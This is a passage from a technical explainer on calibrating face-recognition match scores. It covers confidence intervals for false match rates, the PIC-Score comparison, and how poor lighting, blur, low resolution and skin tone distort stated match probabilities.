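where p is the false match rate. IJB-C has 15.6 million impostor comparisons from 3,531 people. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, they are worth 1.2 million independent ones, and at one in a million they are worth 2.7 million. At the stricter rate, that amounts to fewer than three independent false matches, too few for either rule of thumb, yet researchers do report results on IJB-C at that rate.

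The usual remedy is to resample people instead of pairs. A program draws 100 people at random from the original 100, replacing each one after the draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps the comparisons among the people it drew, recalculates the observed share in each confidence band, and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results forms the interval. Statisticians call this the vertex bootstrap. Another version, the subsets bootstrap, keeps every comparison that involves a drawn person, even if the other person wasn't drawn. Fogliato and colleagues prove that the subsets bootstrap understates the uncertainty of false match rates.

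The method used to calculate intervals can change the conclusion. In one simulation with 50 people and five images each, two algorithms had the same actual false match rate of 10 percent. Three methods, including the subsets bootstrap and one that treated all pairs as independent, gave intervals that made one algorithm look worse than the other. Some studies still resample pairs, including *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026), which lists this among its limitations and recommends checking a reversal it found in the ranking of two face matchers.

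Resampling doesn't help if a test has no errors, because every resample has none either and the interval shrinks to nothing. For rare errors, Fogliato and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, with the effective number N in place of the number of pairs:

(p + z²/2N ± z √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

Here p is the observed error rate, z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, and N is the effective number of independent comparisons. For false matches, N is set to at least half the number of people. If a test of 100 people produced no false matches, N would be 50 and the interval would run from 0 to 7.1 percent. Treating all 495,000 impostor pairs as independent would lower the upper limit to 0.0008 percent. The 7.1 percent limit is very cautious, since the effective number for IJB-C was roughly 1,000 times half its number of people, but 100 people are far too few to support a limit of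 0.0008 percent.

Even results from different people may not be independent. On Morph, a collection of mugshots, some of the Wilson intervals were too narrow. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that photographs taken on the same day may share a camera, a background and lighting. A test of one street camera on one evening has the same weakness, however many people walk past. Filming on many evenings and resampling the evenings too would be safer.

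### The PIC-Score study

Neto and colleagues carried out one of the broader calibration tests in face recognition. They applied their PIC-Score, the conversion that combines density estimates with Bayes' rule, to five recognition models: FaceNet, PFE, ArcFace, MagFace and QMagFace. They used four datasets. Adience has 26,000 images of more than 2,000 people, and many of the images are of poor quality or show young children. ColorFeret has 14,000 images with poses from frontal to profile, LFW has 13,000 news photographs, and Morph contributed 55,000 frontal portraits. They split each dataset into halves with no people in common, learned the conversion on one half and tested it on the other.

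Neto and colleagues set the threshold at a false match rate of one in 1,000 and measured confidence in the system's decision. This confidence is the PIC-Score for a pair the system accepts and 1 minus the PIC-Score for a pair it rejects. They compared this measure with five others.

The first is the distance between the score and the threshold, which Huber and colleagues call intuitive confidence. Its range depends on each model's scores, so there is no reason to expect it to match the observed share of correct decisions.

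The second is the likelihood ratio, following Zeinstra and colleagues. This comparison is unfair because a likelihood ratio can be far above 1 and its advocates don't present it as a percentage. With equal priors, PIC-Score is LR / (1 + LR), so the two contain the same information, and the gap between them in the results comes from the scale.

The third measure comes from *Verification of Sitter Identity Across Historical Portrait Paintings by Confidence-aware Face Recognition* (2022). It treats the pair's own score as the threshold and bases the confidence on the system's error rate at that threshold. The measure is over-confident because that error rate averages over all the easier pairs beyond the threshold. In the worked example, it would give a confidence of 99.98 percent for a score of 0.399, when the right figure is 95 percent.

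The fourth measure is Huber and colleagues' alternative to intuitive confidence. They run each image through the network 100 times and switch off different randomly chosen parts each time. The spread of each number in the embedding serves as its uncertainty. If x and y are the two embeddings, scaled to length 1, and Δxᵢ and Δyᵢ are the uncertainties of their numbers, the uncertainty of the cosine score is

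√(Σ yᵢ² Δxᵢ² + Σ xᵢ² Δyᵢ²)

They then replace the yes-or-no decision with a steep S-shaped curve centred on the threshold, calculate how much uncertainty passes through it, and subtract that from 1 to get a confidence. To test these confidences, they discard the least confident decisions first and check whether the error rate among the rest falls. This shows whether less confident decisions are more likely to be wrong. It can't show whether the confidences are calibrated, because halving all of them would leave their order, and therefore the test results, unchanged.

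The last measure comes from Shi and Jain's *Probabilistic Face Embeddings* (2019), which represents each image by a bell curve for every number in the embedding instead of a single value. If the curves for one image have means μᵢ and variances σᵢ², and those for the other have νᵢ and τᵢ², the score is

−½ Σ [(μᵢ − νᵢ)² / (σᵢ² + τᵢ²) + ln(σᵢ² + τᵢ²)] − constant

Shi and Jain's likelihood score is the logarithm of a density for both images having the same underlying embedding. They note that it has no upper or lower limit, so it isn't a probability that can be checked against 99 percent. Neto and colleagues could apply the last two measures only to PFE, the only one of the five models that provides an uncertainty for each number in an embedding.

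The table gives some of their results, in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | PIC-Score: ECE | PIC-Score: MCE | Distance to threshold: ECE | Likelihood ratio: ECE | Error rate: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, Adience | 2.90 | 15.55 | 23.45 | 24.68 | 26.19 |
| ArcFace, Adience | 1.48 | 18.00 | 20.89 | 19.31 | 38.53 |
| PFE, ColorFeret | 0.96 | 4.07 | 41.64 | 7.17 | 36.81 |
| ArcFace, LFW | 0.89 | 54.99 | 19.15 | 12.04 | 40.58 |
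| ArcFace, Morph | 0.06 | 18.06 | 21.61 | 0.10 | 48.41 |

PIC-Score had the lowest ECE in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Its highest ECE was 2.90, with FaceNet on Adience. FaceNet missed 71 percent of the genuine pairs in that dataset, so a model can be fairly well calibrated and still miss most of them. With PFE, Huber and colleagues' measure had an ECE between 0.91 and 4.36, while Shi and Jain's stayed close to 50.

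A low ECE doesn't rule out large errors in some confidence bands. On Morph with ArcFace, the likelihood ratio had an ECE of 0.10, almost as good as PIC-Score's, but an MCE of 99.14. In at least one band, then, the confidence was off by about 99 percentage points, but the band held so few pairs that it barely affected the average.

PIC-Score's worst case was ArcFace on LFW, with an ECE of 0.89 and an MCE of 54.99. This was the only combination in which another measure, the distance to the threshold, had a lower MCE. Neto and colleagues attribute unstable results on LFW and Morph to bands that contain few pairs. If a band contains one pair with a stated confidence of 55 percent, for example, its gap must be either 45 or 55 points. Across the ten combinations on these two easier datasets, PIC-Score's ECE averaged 0.3 and its MCE 28, compared with 1.3 and 10 on Adience and ColorFeret. Sparse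 bands may not fully explain the ArcFace result, because ArcFace also missed 4.38 percent of genuine pairs on LFW, while MagFace missed 0.05 percent. Without confidence intervals, we can't tell how much of the 55-point gap is due to chance.

The study shows that a score converted using known answers is far better calibrated than measures that were neither designed nor fitted to match observed shares. It doesn't show that density estimates are better than logistic scaling or isotonic regression, because it didn't compare them with either. It also didn't test distribution shift, because both halves of each test came from the same dataset, with the same kinds of cameras and poses. For example, a conversion learned from Morph's portraits was tested only on other Morph portraits. Forensic guidelines cited by Zeinstra and colleagues treat the ability to keep performing under such a shift as a property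 to test separately.

### Combining several images

Neto and colleagues also compared each probe with two or five images of the same person and multiplied the likelihood ratios. With ArcFace on Adience, the share of missed genuine pairs fell from 10.10 percent with one image to 2.57 percent with five, and the ECE fell from 1.48 to 0.11. Most other combinations of model and dataset improved too. They attributed the exceptions mainly to LFW, where 80 percent of people have only one image, but PFE also got worse on ColorFeret, missing 6.60 percent of genuine pairs with one image and 9.08 percent with five, while its ECE rose from 0.96 to 3.03.

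Multiplication requires the comparisons to be independent, which is doubtful here, as it is with successive video frames. Every comparison uses the same probe, so a badly lit probe can lower all five scores at once. A falling ECE is weak evidence that this does no harm. As recognition improves, more pairs move to the ends of the scale, where the system is nearly always right, and this lowers the average gap even if the percentages for the remaining doubtful pairs are badly wrong.

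### Does a threshold of 99.9 percent allow one false match in 1,000?

According to Neto and colleagues, PIC-Score also removes the need to find thresholds by experiment. For a chosen false match rate (FMR), they set the threshold at 1 − FMR, so a rate of one in 1,000 gives a threshold of 99.9 percent.

The rule confuses two error rates. With equal priors, a pair reaches the threshold if g / (g + f) ≥ t, where g and f are the densities of genuine and impostor scores. Rearranging gives f ≤ g(1 − t) / t. Adding up both sides over all accepted scores turns f into the false match rate and g into the share of genuine pairs accepted. That share can't exceed 1, so

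FMR ≤ (1 − t) / t

At a threshold of 99.9 percent, the upper limit is 0.001001, provided the density estimates are right. The actual rate can be much lower, because only pairs exactly at the threshold have a 0.1 percent chance of being impostors, and the chance falls for pairs above it.

In the worked example, a probability of 99.9 percent corresponds to a score of 0.465, where the false match rate is about one in 60,000. At that threshold the system misses 3.2 percent of genuine pairs. A threshold that allowed one false match in 1,000 would be 0.359 and would miss only 0.2 percent. An operator who followed the rule would avoid excess false matches but would turn away many more people than necessary.

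### Calibrated overall, wrong for every group

In the first section's example, checking 1,000 sharp and dim pairs together hid errors in both groups. This can happen because a test over all pairs measures an average. If group k makes up a share wₖ of the pairs in a band and has an observed share of oₖ, the result for the whole band is

o = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … 

If one group is over-confident and the band as a whole is calibrated, at least one other group must be under-confident.

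Checking one characteristic at a time may miss the problem. In this invented example, 1,000 pairs all receive a score of 90 percent, with 250 pairs in each combination of skin tone and exposure. Strong light washes out detail in lighter faces, and weak light hides it in darker ones.

| Share genuine | Overexposed | Underexposed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 84% | 96% | 90% |
| Darker skin | 96% | 84% | 90% |
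| Both | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The system seems calibrated overall, and also for each skin tone and each kind of exposure, but its scores are off by 6 points for every combination of the two. Testers would therefore have to split the results by lighting, resolution and demographic group, and by combinations of these where they have enough data.

Real systems do differ between groups. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019) notes that the false match rate at a given score may depend on race, especially at extreme thresholds. Salvador and colleagues, and Brown and Russell, found differences between groups in stated probabilities too. *Does Face Recognition Accuracy Get Better With Age?* (2019) found clearly worse results for older people. To rule out an accident of sampling, the researchers drew 860 people from each age group 100 times, and the older group still did worse.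 But 860 was 80 percent of the older people in the dataset, so the draws overlapped heavily. For a simple average, the spread between such draws is only about half the real uncertainty.

The strength of the evidence can differ even between individuals. Zeinstra and colleagues tested how well simple facial measurements, such as the angle of the eyes, could identify a person in a balaclava. The angle was good evidence for people whose outer eye corners were unusually low but little better than guessing for those with level eyes, so an average over everyone would not have described either group accurately.

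Splitting results into groups requires much more data. Three levels of lighting, three of resolution and six demographic groups make 54 combinations. To put just 300 pairs from each into the 99 percent band, the worked example would need about 5 million independent pairs. Two or three of 54 correctly calculated 95 percent intervals would also miss the true value by chance, so testers should choose the groups before they see the results and recheck surprising ones on new people. Small groups can look better than they are. If a group has 40 independent pairs in the band and all of them are genuine, the Wilson interval still extends down to 91 percent.

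## What do dim light, blur and low resolution do to match scores?

A formula that converts match scores into probabilities relies on genuine and impostor pairs having the same score distributions as in the calibration set. Poor images change both distributions. Genuine pairs score lower because the images retain less facial detail. Impostor pairs can score higher because networks tend to give similar embeddings to faces that are too degraded to recognise. The displayed probability may therefore be too low or too high.

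### How a camera loses a face

Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that land on a pixel varies at random by about the square root of the average. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons on average, the count varies by about 100, or 1 percent. In light 100 times dimmer, it collects 100 and the count varies by about 10, or 10 percent. The edge of a cheekbone may be only a few percent darker than the skin beside it, so in dim light this noise hides it. Amplifying the signal brightens the picture but amplifies the noise too, and software that smooths out the noise also removes fine creases and the edges of the eyelids.

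A camera can gather more light by keeping its shutter open longer, but someone walking across the view at 1.4 metres per second moves almost 5 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second, so every edge smears over about a third of the width of a face. A wider lens opening also lets in more light, but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus. Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, list motion blur and poor focus among the reasons a picture can show a face without showing whose it is.

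Deep shadow and strong light reduce the shading that shows a face's shape. Most image files store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. Skin that reaches 255 everywhere has no shading left, and darkening the file later only turns the white patch grey. A face in deep shadow may have only the values from 0 to 25, which leaves few steps to show the shape of the nose and brow. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured shading as the average difference between the skin's pixels and their mean brightness. In mugshots from the Morph dataset, it was about 35 steps for faces of medium brightness, 24 for the darkest 5 percent of images and 26 for the brightest 5 percent.

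The farther a face is from the camera, the fewer pixels it covers. Faces in surveillance footage typically measure 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 pixels, according to *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation* (Chai, Ng and colleagues, 2023). A 16 × 16 image has 256 pixels, about 2 percent of the 12,544 in a standard 112 × 112 crop. Software fills in the rest by interpolation, which smooths the picture but adds no evidence about the person. Many different sharp faces could have produced the same small image. *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (Dilaver and Riggan, 2026) gives this as a reason why software that reconstructs detail can change the identity of the face.

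Compression discards more detail to save space. JPEG, for example, divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and usually stores the finest variations in each block least precisely. A face 32 pixels wide covers about 16 blocks, and heavy compression may leave each with little more than its average brightness. In the Dillon case, the officer photographed a security screen with his phone, so the image passed through a second lens and sensor and was probably compressed again.

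Dim light, blur and low resolution also make it harder to locate the eyes, nose and mouth, which the software uses to align the face. In a face 20 pixels wide, the eyes are only about six pixels apart. If the detector places one eye one pixel too high, an alignment based on the eyes tilts the face by about 9 degrees. This shifts the features away from their usual positions in the images used to train the network.

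Noise, shadow and other kinds of image damage each remove some of the information about the face that determines the embedding's direction. The direction then depends more on what remains in the image, including the damage itself. The embedding's 512 numbers don't stand for separate traits, so we can't say, for example, that noise erases the number for skin texture.

### Genuine scores fall

In *Probabilistic Face Embeddings*, Shi and Jain took one good photograph of each person in LFW, added blur, noise or a covering patch in increasing amounts, and compared each damaged copy with the original. An undamaged copy would score 1. With enough damage of any of the three kinds, the average score fell to about 0, which is typical for clear portraits of two different people. This comparison was easier than matching two separate photographs, because each copy had the same pose, expression and age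 as the original.

They then looked at real images from IJB-A, a collection of photographs and video frames, and found that the genuine pairs with the lowest scores mostly combined a good image with a poor one. A police search that compares a doorbell frame with custody portraits also combines a poor image with good ones. Dilaver and Riggan report that recent methods rank the right person first around 25 to 50 percent less often on two surveillance collections, TinyFace and SurvFace, than on standard benchmarks.

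### Unrecognisable faces resemble one another

Shi and Jain also compared damaged images of different people, and the scores rose towards 1 as the damage increased. Heavy blur has this effect because it eventually turns any face into the same smooth oval. In IJB-A, too, the highest-scoring impostor pairs consisted entirely of poor images.

More surprisingly, different kinds of damage lead to similar embeddings. Deng, Xiong and colleagues damaged a tenth of 10,000 training photographs with blur, low resolution, covering, rotation or warping, then had a program group all the embeddings by distance. The unrecognisable faces formed a single cluster instead of scattering between different people's images. Rotation and warping resemble the effects of misplaced landmarks, though the researchers distorted the faces more than a small landmark error would.

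Unrecognisable faces also clustered together when the images had not been artificially damaged. When the researchers grouped faces that a detector had found in WIDER Face, a collection of everyday scenes, the largest cluster was at least 100 times the size of any other and contained only unrecognisable faces, some dark, some blurred and some partly hidden. The centres of the clusters from the two collections were very close, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95.

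Across three collections, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) within the cluster of unrecognisable faces ranged from 0.32 to 0.43. If those are distances between pairs, the typical cosine between two of these faces is about 0.6. If they are distances to the cluster's centre, it is lower, about 0.3 to 0.5. Both figures are far above the near-zero cosine for clear photographs of strangers, and City Sentinel's threshold of 0.35 would accept many pairs of unrecognisable faces. In ten training runs, unrecognisable faces were about as close to each other as clear photographs of one person.

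Nobody has established why the cluster forms. Deng, Xiong and colleagues suggest that it has to do with learning very fine distinctions, because they saw similar clusters in networks that recognise clothing or whole bodies. The cluster's centre differs from the centre of the recognisable embeddings, so the cluster isn't simply the average face. They found it in several networks trained with different methods, so it doesn't seem to be specific to one product.

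Recognisable and unrecognisable faces were about as far apart as the faces of two different people. A blurred frame should therefore seldom score high against a sharp portrait of a stranger, and the main risk in comparing blurred images with sharp ones is a missed match. The risk of a false match rises if the gallery also contains poor-quality images, because a poor-quality probe will tend to resemble them whoever they show.

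Only some low-resolution images fall into the cluster. Chai and colleagues measured how far the faces in TinyFace were from the cluster's centre and found that the distribution of distances had two peaks, one next to the cluster and one well away from it. Two faces with equally few pixels can therefore differ greatly in how recognisable they are.

### The length of an embedding

The length of a face embedding, which cosine similarity ignores, gives some indication of image quality. *Local and Global Feature Attention Fusion Network for Face Recognition* (2024) credits Ranjan and colleagues with first proposing this connection.

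Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021) designed the *MagFace* training method to strengthen the link between image quality and embedding length. ArcFace uses the same margin for every image, but in MagFace the margin grows with the embedding's length, and a separate term rewards length. For a clear image near its person's centre, the reward outweighs the penalty from the larger margin, so training makes the embedding long. For a blurred image far from the centre, the larger margin adds a bigger penalty, so the embedding stays shorter. Meng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best length increases as an image gets closer to its own person's centre and further from other people's.

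Kim, Jain and Liu (2022), in *AdaFace*, observed that length also tends to rise with image quality in networks trained with ordinary margins. Among 1,534 training images, some of them artificially degraded, the correlation between length and an automatic score for visual quality was 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. They used length to give less weight in training to images that are both difficult and poor in quality. They argue that a network trained on unidentifiable faces will rely on clues such as clothing colour or image resolution.

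Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding. Its formula divides by the two lengths, ‖a‖ and ‖b‖, so doubling every number in an embedding doubles the top and bottom of the fraction and leaves the score the same. Suppose two clear portraits have embeddings of length 100 and two blurred frames have embeddings of length 20, with an angle of 60 degrees in each pair. Both pairs score 0.5, whereas without the division they would score 5,000 and 200. Meng and colleagues kept the cosine so that existing systems could use their network without changing how they compare faces. But the division doesn't affect direction, so the cluster of unrecognisable faces still raises the score.

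Recent work suggests that length is a weaker sign of quality than the AdaFace result implied. Dilaver and Riggan found a correlation of only 0.10 between length and SER-FIQ on 1,000 images. SER-FIQ estimates how useful an image is for recognition by measuring how stable its embedding remains when parts of the network are switched off, while the score used for AdaFace measures how good the image looks. *FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) found that length and estimated usefulness rise together among the worst images but move in opposite directions among better ones. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (Belabbaci, Wani and Terhörst, 2026) cites earlier work that reports that blur, covering or lighting can make an embedding longer.

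### What happens to the percentages

In the worked example, impostor scores had a mean of 0.05 and genuine scores a mean of 0.65, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. With a prior of one half, the log odds of a match at score s were 60(s − 0.35). A system calibrated on those good photographs keeps using this formula when the images get worse.

Suppose first that only the genuine mean falls, to 0.45, as it might when a system compares dim frames with sharp portraits. The correct log odds are then

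[(s − 0.05)² − (s − 0.45)²] / (2 × 0.10²) = 40(s − 0.25)

For a pair of images that scores 0.30, the old formula gives log odds of −3, or a 5 percent probability of a match. The system therefore reports with 95 percent confidence that the images show different people. The correct log odds are +2, so such pairs show the same person 88 percent of the time.

If both images are poor, the impostor mean may rise too, say to 0.25. The correct log odds become

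[(s − 0.25)² − (s − 0.45)²] / (2 × 0.10²) = 20(s − 0.35)

At every score, the true log-odds of a match are one third of what the old formula gives, so a stated 99 percent is really 82 percent and a stated 95 percent is really 73 percent.

| Match score | Stated probability of same person | Correct if only the genuine mean falls | Correct if the impostor mean also rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.273 | 1% | 72% | 18% |
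| 0.300 | 5% | 88% | 27% |
| 0.350 | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| 0.399 | 95% | 99.7% | 73% |
| 0.427 | 99% | 99.9% | 82% |

Calibration can therefore fail in either direction. In the third column, the system understates the chance of a match at every score shown. In the last column, it is over-confident about both matches and non-matches.

Even with a fixed threshold, error rates rise when poor images shift the scores. With good photographs and a threshold of 0.427, the system misses 1.3 percent of genuine pairs and accepts about one impostor pair in 12,000. When the mean score for genuine pairs falls to 0.45, it misses 41 percent of them. When the mean score for impostor pairs also rises to 0.25, it accepts one impostor pair in 26.

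In the extreme case, both images are so poor that genuine and impostor scores have the same distribution. The likelihood ratio is then 1 at every score, so the correct probability is the prior. For example, two completely black images might have a cosine similarity of 0.90. The old formula would convert that to nearly 100 percent, but with a prior of 50 percent, the correct probability is 50 percent.

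These shifts are invented, and real distributions also change shape. If a collection has two peaks, as TinyFace does, some image pairs may score much as they would with good photographs, while others carry almost no information. A single pair of bell curves would not describe either group well.

### Why no conversion from the score alone can work

A conversion that uses only the match score must give the same probability to every pair with the same score. Let g₁ and f₁ be the densities of genuine and impostor scores for good images, and g₂ and f₂ the densities for poor ones. With equal priors, one conversion can be right for both at a score s only if

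g₁(s) / f₁(s) = g₂(s) / f₂(s)

If only the genuine mean falls, the two sides are equal only at a score of 0.55. If the impostor mean also rises, they are equal only at 0.35, where both give 50 percent. This holds however the developer learns the conversion, whether by logistic scaling, isotonic regression or density estimates, and a larger calibration set doesn't help.

Adding poor images to the calibration set makes the percentages right only on average. The table shows the best single probability for a score of 0.427 when both means shift for the poor pairs.

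| Share of poor pairs in the calibration set | Best single probability at 0.427 |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 83% |
| All | 82% |

If 10 percent of pairs are poor, the system assigns 89 percent confidence to every pair at this score. The correct figures are 99 percent for sharp pairs and 82 percent for poor ones. Even a small share of poor pairs has a large effect because their genuine and impostor scores overlap around 0.427, while few sharp pairs score near it. When the two kinds are equally common, poor pairs outnumber sharp ones at this score by 14 to 1. The system would be calibrated overall but would understate the evidence in good photographs.

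A changed prior, as in a search of a large gallery, also makes a stated percentage wrong, but this error can be corrected without knowing anything about the images. Changing the prior multiplies the odds by the same factor at every score. When the mean score for genuine pairs falls, the factor needed varies with the score, from about 148 at 0.30 to 20 at 0.40 and 1 at 0.55. When the mean for impostor pairs shifts too, high probabilities have to come down and low ones have to go up. Changing the prior can't do both, because it moves every probability in the same direction. In either case, the system needs some information about the images besides their match score to correct the percentages.

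### Brightness and skin tone

Poor exposure affects some groups more than others. Wu and colleagues examined 127,319 mugshots from the Morph dataset, all taken with broadly consistent indoor lighting. Average skin brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, was about 139 for Black men, 144 for Black women, 188 for white men and 191 for white women. Across all four groups, genuine and impostor scores separated best when skin brightness was between 160 and 205. About 60 percent of the images of white people fell in that range, compared with 24 percent of those of Black men and 28 percent of those of Black women.

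According to a 2022 NIST report quoted by Wu and colleagues, a camera records only a limited range of brightness, so a setting that suits light skin may leave dark skin under-exposed. NIST attributes missed matches largely to poor quality in one or both photographs.

Wu and colleagues set the match threshold so that one in 10,000 impostor pairs among white men falsely matched, then applied it to everyone. The table shows ArcFace's results for each group's more common exposure problem. "Very dark" and "very bright" mean the darkest 5 percent and the brightest 5 percent of all images.

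| Impostor pairs | False match rate at middling brightness | False match rate with both images badly exposed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men, both very bright | 0.0096% | 0.0255% | 2.7 |
| White women, both very bright | 0.0359% | 0.1014% | 2.8 |
| Black men, both very dark | 0.0374% | 0.0462% | 1.2 |
| Black women, both very dark | 0.3273% | 0.5188% | 1.6 |

The rate also rose in all four groups with a commercial product. The increase was smaller than with ArcFace except among Black men, where it was 50 percent, compared with 24 percent for ArcFace. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the similarity score for two different people rose from 0.005 when their photographs were well exposed to 0.339 when both were too dark. If one image was dark and the other bright, impostor scores fell, but genuine scores fell further, so the system missed more genuine pairs.

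Better lighting would help, but it would not make one threshold fair to everyone, because exposure accounts for only part of the difference between groups. Even at medium brightness, ArcFace falsely matched Black women 34 times as often as white men, a much higher ratio than any in the table. The commercial product falsely matched Black women 2.7 times as often.

These mugshots were also far better than the poor images in the worked example. For Black men, the distance between the mean genuine and mean impostor scores fell from 9.9 standard deviations at medium brightness to 8.9 when both images were very dark. In the example, it falls from 6 to 4 and then to 2.

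Over-exposure can put white people at a disadvantage. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) studied genuine pairs of women in Morph, where white women had lower average scores than Black women. Selecting 1,000 pairs from each group in which the two images had almost equal brightness shrank the gap between the groups' score distributions by 46.8 percent. Another selection, which avoided faces whose pixels bunched around a single brightness (often close to pure white for white women), reduced the gap by 57.6 percent. Average scores rose in both groups, and more for white women. But the researchers selected existing photographs rather than taking new ones under better light. Pairs with matching brightness may also be alike in other ways, such as having been taken closer together in time, so lighting may not explain the whole improvement.

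In *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment*, Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) artificially brightened and darkened studio portraits of 17 people with darker skin and 57 with lighter skin. They concluded that over-exposure harmed recognition more for darker-skinned people, while under-exposure harmed it about equally for both groups. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the harm from how quickly errors fell as they discarded the images that scored worst on their exposure measure. A slow fall might mean only that the measure picked out the wrong images.

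Wu and colleagues found that when both images were moderately over-exposed, ArcFace's false match rate was 2.5 times its rate at middling exposure for Black men and 1.3 times for white men. The rate didn't rise for Black women, though there were fewer over-exposed pairs of them. Over-exposure may therefore be rarer in photographs of Black people but more damaging when it happens, at least for men.

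Dark skin doesn't seem to cause false matches by itself. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes a comparison of Black men's images from ordinary impostor pairs with images from the highest-scoring impostor pairs. Human ratings of skin tone barely differed between the two sets. But hardly any of the men had light skin, so the comparison is weak evidence about differences across the full range of skin tones.

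Brightness is also an unreliable measure of image quality, because a well-lit dark face and a badly lit light face can have the same average brightness. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) tested standard quality measures on three collections of faces. An overall quality score showed no noticeable difference between skin tones, but the measure based on average brightness gave lower values for darker skin. A system that lowered its confidence scores when average brightness was low would therefore lower them for good photographs of darker-skinned people.

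## How far does calibration fail when measured on poor images?

No published study seems to have calibrated a current face-recognition product on good portraits and then measured its stated confidence on dim or blurred camera frames. The nearest direct evidence is a 2014 study of an older kind of system and a single result from 2026. The remaining evidence is error rates, which show that scores shift on poor images but only partly show how stated confidence changes.

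### Direct measurements

In *Score Calibration in Face Recognition*, Mandasari and colleagues tested calibration on two difficult collections of real images: MOBIO, recorded with mobile phones, and SCface, taken by surveillance cameras at several distances. Their system used inter-session variability modelling, a statistical method that separates differences between pictures of one person, such as lighting and pose, from differences between people.

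They first converted the scores with a simple linear formula like the one inside logistic scaling. When read as likelihood ratios, the converted scores were less misleading about the strength of the evidence than the original scores, as measured by the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr).

Their second method, categorical calibration, also uses information about the images. It improved verification as well as calibration. A single increasing conversion from score to probability can't improve verification, because it keeps the pairs in the same order. In the worked example, the log odds at a score s are 60(s − 0.35) when both images are sharp and 40(s − 0.25) when a dim frame is compared with a sharp portrait. A sharp pair that scores 0.36 has a 65 percent chance of being genuine, while a mixed pair that scores 0.30 has an 88 percent chance. A score threshold of 0.35 accepts the sharp pair and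 rejects the mixed pair, even though the mixed pair is more likely to be genuine. Using a separate formula for each category corrects this by ranking the pairs by their probability of being genuine.

Categories of this kind have to describe both images in a pair. Ali's *Biometric Score Calibration for Forensic Face Recognition* describes a typical forensic comparison as one between a picture from an unknown source, such as security footage, and a picture from a known suspect. A formula learned from pairs of security frames would be wrong for that comparison.

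The 2014 results show that calibration can help on difficult images. A company that calibrates on portraits and sells to shops also needs to know how wrong the portrait formula is on frames from a shop camera. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It reports that one model trained on IMFDB, a set of faces from films, had a much higher expected calibration error (ECE) on SCface, where it was over-confident. But the people and cameras changed along with the image quality, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from poor images.

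In the tests described earlier, neither Xu and colleagues nor Neto and colleagues moved a conversion from good images to poor ones.

Research on other kinds of image classifier is consistent with the SCface result. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Ovadia and colleagues found calibration gets worse when the data change, even where a classifier keeps some of its accuracy. Guillory and colleagues found that natural changes in the data also make estimates of accuracy based on a classifier's confidence less reliable. Those classifiers sort images into known categories, so the effect may be larger or smaller for faces.

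### What error rates reveal about calibration

Error rates are indirect evidence, but they do limit what the correct probabilities can be. Suppose an operator keeps the same threshold while the images get worse. If FMR is the false match rate and FNMR the false non-match rate, the likelihood ratios for the two possible decisions are

LR(accepted) = (1 − FNMR) / FMR

LR(rejected) = FNMR / (1 − FMR)

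If both error rates rise, the first ratio falls and the second rises. Both move towards 1, so each decision is weaker evidence. A system calibrated on the better images will then be over-confident about both decisions, at least on average.

When genuine and impostor scores both fall, more genuine pairs miss the threshold, so a rejection becomes weaker evidence that the people are different. An acceptance may become stronger or weaker evidence that they are the same. For example, a system might accept 99 percent of genuine pairs and 0.1 percent of impostor pairs when the images are sharp, a likelihood ratio of 990. If blur reduced those rates to 20 and 0.05 percent, the ratio would fall to 400, so a match would be weaker evidence even though the false match rate had halved.

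In Wu and colleagues' mugshots, described in the previous section, ArcFace's false match rate for white women rose from 0.0359 to 0.1014 percent at a fixed threshold when both images were very bright. If the system still accepted nearly all genuine pairs, the likelihood ratio of an accepted pair fell from about 2,800 to about 990. With a prior of one half, the share of accepted pairs that are genuine would fall only from 99.96 to 99.90 percent, but with a prior of 1 in 1,000 it would fall from 74 to 50 percent. A modest exposure problem that seems harmless at a passport gate could therefore matter a great deal in a search, where few of the compared pairs are genuine.

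These ratios are averages over all accepted or all rejected pairs, so they can't be used to check the probability that a system assigns to a particular score.

### NIST's results by type of image

NIST has compared image types for more than a decade. In 2013 it added 140,000 webcam images, taken in poorly controlled conditions, to a test that already used 1.6 million faces. According to SecureIDNews' *NIST*, no algorithm worked well on the webcam images. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Face Identification Algorithms* (Grother and Ngan, 2014) classifies the mugshots in the tests as reasonable in quality, the visa photographs as moderate and the webcam images, which came from detention operations, as poor.

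Algorithms improved greatly in the following years, but the gap between image types remained. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. It warns that accuracy declines without a dedicated photographic setting and quality checks, and documents this for webcam images and unconstrained "wild" photographs.

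NIST (2021) then added two sets of photographs that allow a cleaner comparison, one from airport immigration lanes and the other from kiosks for registered travellers. It searched both against the same gallery of portraits that closely follow the international standard, so any difference in results must come from the new photographs or the people in them.

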